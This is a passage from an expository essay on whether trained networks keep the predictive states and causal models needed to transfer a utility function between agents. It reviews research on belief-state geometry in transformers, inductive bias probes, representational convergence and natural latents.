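Now suppose 90% of visitors bring gifts, and joy still matches the gift with probability 0.8 whether or not there is one. The mismatch N is independent of X by construction, but it is no longer independent of Y, because N is 1 on 20% of all days and on only about 3% of joyful days (0.02/0.74). So N can be an independent factor alongside X but not alongside Y. Unless the independence of X and N is a coincidence, the gift comes before the joy. This method only works if the chance of a mismatch is the same with or without a gift. Otherwise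 N would not be independent of X either, and we could not use that independence to infer which came first.

Factored spaces can also handle variables at different levels of detail, such as a letter and its language. Ordinary causal graphs handle such pairs awkwardly, because nobody can change the language while leaving the text as it is. An exact natural latent is a function of each observable, so its history is contained in each observable's history. The language two letters share therefore comes no later than either letter. That order holds whether an editor chose the language or the second writer copied it from the first, so it doesn't determine whether translating the first letter would change the second.

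### What an agent's choices reveal

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent makes the best decision under a wide range of interventions on its environment, an observer could reconstruct a causal model from its decisions, for almost all environments that meet their conditions. If the agent's decisions are only nearly the best, the reconstruction is approximate. This gives a designer reason to be more optimistic that two agents will share a causal model, even if observations alone don't determine causes.

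Suppose a visitor brings the woman a gift regardless of how she sounded on the phone. An agent can either take a guaranteed payment s or bet that she is joyful and win 1 if she is. An agent that knows gifts cause joy prefers the bet when s is below 0.8, while one that knows joy causes gifts prefers it only when s is below 0.5. By varying s, an observer can find the probability the agent assigns to joy after do(X = 1). Two agents that always bet well after such interventions must agree about the effect of the gift, even if they learned about it in different ways.

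The result applies to decisions that do not influence the other variables on which the utility depends. The bet meets this condition because it doesn't affect the woman's mood, but the visitor's decision about bringing a gift doesn't meet it. The reconstructed model covers only variables that influence the utility, so two agents with different goals may have learned different parts of the environment. The theorem also assumes a utility function already defined on the environment's variables, which is what a translator is trying to find.

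Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers the effects of interventions, not counterfactuals. If a harm-averse agent refuses to give a drug, its refusal might show that it believes the drug helps some patients and harms others, rather than having no effect. But a trial that recorded only treatment and recovery couldn't show whether that belief was true.

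## What trained networks keep and discard

The uniqueness theorems apply to ideal predictors. To transfer a utility function to a real AI system, a designer needs the system to contain the minimal predictive states, or something that determines them. Training doesn't guarantee this, because a network might predict well using shortcuts that merge distinct predictive states.

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of neural network used in current language models. A transformer reads text in units called tokens. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. They are among the network's activations. Training adjusts the network to give the actual next token a higher probability.

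### Belief states in the activations

Suppose the tokens come from a hidden Markov model. A predictor can't see the hidden state, so it needs a belief state η, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Let T<sup>(x)</sup> be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the model, in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After token x, the new belief state is

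η′ = ηT<sup>(x)</sup> / (ηT<sup>(x)</sup>**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, in an endless cycle. The table applies the formula to an observer who starts watching at an unknown point.

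| Tokens seen | Belief that the 0, the 1 or the random bit is due | Next token is 0 | Token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, then 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three belief states give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for the token after that. A network that kept only next-token probabilities would merge them.

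Shai and colleagues tested whether real networks merge such states by training small transformers on processes with known belief states, then fitting a linear regression from the activations to the correct beliefs. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional activations, even when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, all the points collapsed to the centre.

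A second process emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely followed distances between next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31). These beliefs were spread across all the layers rather than contained in any single one. The last layer only has to produce the next token, so it can drop distinctions between belief states that share a forecast.

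A recurrent network carries forward only its own state, so it has to keep these distinctions to predict every next token as well as possible. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so the argument applies to it less directly. One hand-built transformer solves the exclusive-or task without encoding the beliefs linearly. The linear encoding is therefore an empirical finding about training, and these experiments tested it only on processes with three to five hidden states.

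Linear encoding would make translation easier. If hidden state i has utility u<sub>i</sub>, the expected utility Σ η<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub> is linear in the belief, so a linear map could read it from the activations. But a successful regression doesn't show which world model the network uses. The generators G and G′ described earlier produce the same sequence with different hidden states. The correct belief about either one depends only on the last symbol, so a regression would find both sets of beliefs in any network that encodes that symbol.

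### Language models and unfamiliar processes

Shai and colleagues tested transformers that had been trained on the process in question. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether general language models form belief states about a process they meet only in a prompt. Six openly available models were given sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear regression recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, next-token predictions could not explain the fit.

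Balcells and colleagues also edited the activations at the last ten letters, replacing the model's belief with another one. The model's forecast moved towards what the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. But every belief state includes a forecast of the next token, and the edit may have worked through that part alone. They leave unresolved whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

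The forecasts were also worse than the activations would have allowed. For the main model, they were typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. A network can therefore contain a distinction that its behaviour barely reflects. A designer might read a valued fact from the activations, but couldn't assume that it would affect the network's behaviour. The processes were ones that the models predict well, so they may not be typical.

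None of these networks chose actions that affected their later observations. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interacting agents. The corresponding theoretical object for these agents is the ε-transducer, the version of causal states that treats actions as inputs.

### Fewer dimensions than a classical model

Some sequences have no hidden Markov model with finitely many states. A generalised hidden Markov model calculates the probability of a sequence with the same matrix products, but η need not be a list of probabilities. Only the results have to be valid probabilities. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on two sequences of this kind. A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate the first, Bloch Walk. A generalised model with three dimensions can generate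 the second, Moon, but no finite quantum system can.

The networks ran on ordinary computers. Their activations are real numbers, so they can store the coordinates of a generalised state directly. Riechers and colleagues compared the theoretical angles between states with those recovered from transformers and from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. R² was at least 0.99 for both Bloch Walk and Moon. For the belief states of a classical approximation based on the last three tokens, R² was between 0.42 and 0.56 for Bloch Walk and 0.36 for Moon.

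These representations use fewer coordinates than any finite classical model, but they don't make fewer distinctions, since two coordinates can locate any of the infinitely many points on a disc. Pasts with different futures still get different points, so the representation determines the causal state, which a single draw from Löhr's small generators does not. A utility function that is still well defined after the reduction to causal states can therefore be restated on these points, up to the precision of the activations. If it is also an affine function of the forecasts, as Kosoy requires of instrumental rewards, a linear map can recover it.

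Networks lose predictive information when they divide the world into parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into one stream of tokens, without marking which part of a token came from which process. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state. A joint belief about all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations.

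Keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information when the processes are independent given the tokens. To break this condition, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who can't tell which tokens are genuine has correlated beliefs about the five processes, and separate beliefs omit those correlations. The transformers' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near ten when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded and recovered some of the lost information.

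A utility function can depend on correlations that separate beliefs about each variable omit. Suppose a message reveals that two hidden coins match, but not which face they show. The joint belief gives a match probability 1. Separate beliefs give each coin an even chance of heads, so treating the coins as independent gives a match probability 1/2. An agent that values a match at 1 and a mismatch at 0 would then underestimate its expected utility by half, even though knowing that the coins match helps predict one from the other.

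### What a network uses on a new task

A designer who restates a goal inside a network also needs to know how the network will apply it to new situations. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that computational mechanics doesn't predict how a transformer will generalise to sequences held out from training.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this with an *inductive bias probe*. They take a network trained to predict sequences and a world model with known states, such as the positions on a game board. They give each state a random label of 0 or 1, train the network further on a small set of labelled examples, and check its answers on other inputs. They repeat this with new labels. Each labelling is in effect a utility function on the states, so the probe measures how well a network learns a goal from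 a few examples.

One score measures whether the network gives the same answer for different move sequences that lead to the same state. Another measures whether its answers differ across labellings for inputs in different states. Both scores are 1 for a perfect network and 0 for one that does no better than an uninformative network.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that networks treat two states as alike when both allow the same next tokens. In the board game Othello, two different positions can have the same legal moves. The table shows the scores for networks trained on Othello games. (Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a state forward.)

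| Network | Same position treated alike | Different positions told apart, same legal moves | Different positions told apart, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.632 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.563 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.703 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.682 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.653 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network was worse at telling positions apart when they had the same legal moves, and all the gaps are statistically significant. This is the loss described earlier for a statistic that predicts only the next reading. The loss is only partial, because merging the positions completely would give a score of about 0. Causal states would keep these positions separate if they lead to different later moves.

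A simpler test resembles de Blanc's corridor. Each token moves an agent left or right on a line of five cells, or leaves it in place. The three middle cells allow the same moves with the same probabilities, so the next-token forecast is the same in all three. The networks' top predictions were always legal, which requires knowing when the agent has reached an end. After further training on random labels, the transformer scored 0.626 at telling the middle cells apart and 0.710 on pairs of cells that allow different moves. A goal of standing in the third cell would therefore be harder to teach than a goal of standing at an end.

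Learning to predict can even make a network more likely to merge different positions. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.843 at telling Othello positions apart, compared with 0.624 for one pretrained to predict games, while the two scored almost equally at treating the same position alike. But the pretrained transformer learned real functions of the board much better. It was 95.6% accurate on whether black or white had more pieces, compared with 75.4% for the one without pretraining. With 500 labeled examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer's score for telling positions apart rose to 0.853, but its score for treating the same position alike fell from 0.703 to 0.578.

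Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search returned a different incorrect formula for each of five samples, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Missing information about the masses doesn't fully explain this failure, because the training data included two labelled points from every test orbit, and only the distance varies within an orbit. A simple method given the true state recovered the law in all five samples.

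These results are compatible with those of Shai and colleagues. Earlier researchers had used simple probes to find the Othello board in a transformer's activations. A regression shows that information is present, while an inductive bias probe tests what a network relies on when it has few examples. A translation that places a goal on the right activations could therefore succeed even if a few labelled examples would not be enough.

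### Do different networks converge?

If two networks keep the same distinctions, a designer might match their states without first working out the minimal ones. Huh and colleagues' 2024 Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts converge. They also cite the success of grafting and merging, in which engineers combine separately trained networks.

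Experiments with known processes give more controlled evidence. Riechers and colleagues found essentially the same arrangement of belief states in transformers and three kinds of recurrent network. But those networks had all learned the same sequences, so to predict them well they had to agree in their forecasts. Networks that predict similarly well can still generalise differently. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on Othello, and nearly all the moves each one predicted were legal. After further training to predict which side had more pieces, their accuracy on that task ranged from 79.2% to 97.0%.

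Critics of the hypothesis attribute convergence to shared human data. People photograph things they find interesting, from angles they find natural, and write about the same things, so an image model and a language model can both learn the concept of a car. Similar architectures, with similar biases toward simple solutions, make convergence even more likely. If this explanation is right, a network trained only on protein folding or quantum simulations might learn concepts with no human counterpart.

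A defender can reply that the problem is narrow data, and that networks trained on photographs, medical scans, protein structures and everything else would converge. The critics answer that people chose the instruments that recorded all this data. They add that physics uses different concepts at different scales, which don't always fit together smoothly, so more data might produce a patchwork instead of a single model. Current evidence doesn't settle this, because testing it would require capable networks trained on data that depended little on human choices.

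The shared-data explanation weakens the case for utility translation less than it weakens claims about reality. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem already assumes that the two agents agree about the observables, and training on human records is one way to produce that agreement. But the reassurance then depends on how engineers train the network, and could disappear if they used different data.

Convergence on common objects is also weak evidence of convergence on rare ones. Suppose researchers compare two networks on 10,000 pictures, scoring the similarity of each pair of representations from 0 to 1 and averaging the scores. One picture shows an anaesthetised patient who may be in pain, and only one of the networks represents whether he is. Even a score of 0 on that picture would lower the average by at most 0.0001. Training also weights cases by how often they occur. If knowing about the pain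 saves one bit on one token in a billion, it lowers the average loss by a billionth of a bit per token. Early in training, Shai and colleagues' transformers dropped correlations that would have helped them far more often than that.

Human text widens the prediction target because it records what many people observed. A missing man's happiness can affect what someone else writes, even if the friend who worries about him never reads it. But predicting the friend's letters only requires a model of the worry. A network could represent that people care whether the man is well without having a variable for his actual well-being.

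### Testing for natural latents

The convergence that Wentworth and Lorell cite is indirect evidence for natural latents, because two networks could have similar representations of something that satisfies neither mediation nor redundancy. The studies of belief states and inductive biases described above didn't measure those conditions either.

A direct test would start by estimating the mediation and redundancy errors of a candidate latent Λ for two observables. Researchers would then train several networks to predict the observables, check that each network's internal variables mediate between the observables, and measure how much uncertainty about Λ those variables leave. The translation theorem gives an upper limit on that uncertainty, so a larger value would mean that a measurement was wrong or an assumption had failed. Researchers would learn more from checking whether the theorem's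 conditions hold, to a good approximation, for concepts that people care about.

Shai and colleagues' experiment on the exclusive-or process is a small test of part of this, although they designed it for another purpose. At any cut in the infinite sequence, the past and the future each determine, with probability 1, where the groups of three begin. If the cut falls after the first random bit, the past contains that bit and the future determines it, because it is the exclusive-or of the next two symbols. If the cut falls after the second, the past determines the next symbol, which the future contains. Both sides therefore determine the causal state, which makes it an exact natural latent. It contains about 2.25 bits, and the trained transformer encoded beliefs about it.

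In Mess3, by contrast, every hidden state can emit every token and move to every other state, so no past rules out any future and no exact natural latent exists. The transformer still represented the belief states of Mess3. So finding a variable in a trained network is not evidence that the variable is a natural latent, or that another agent's latents would determine it.
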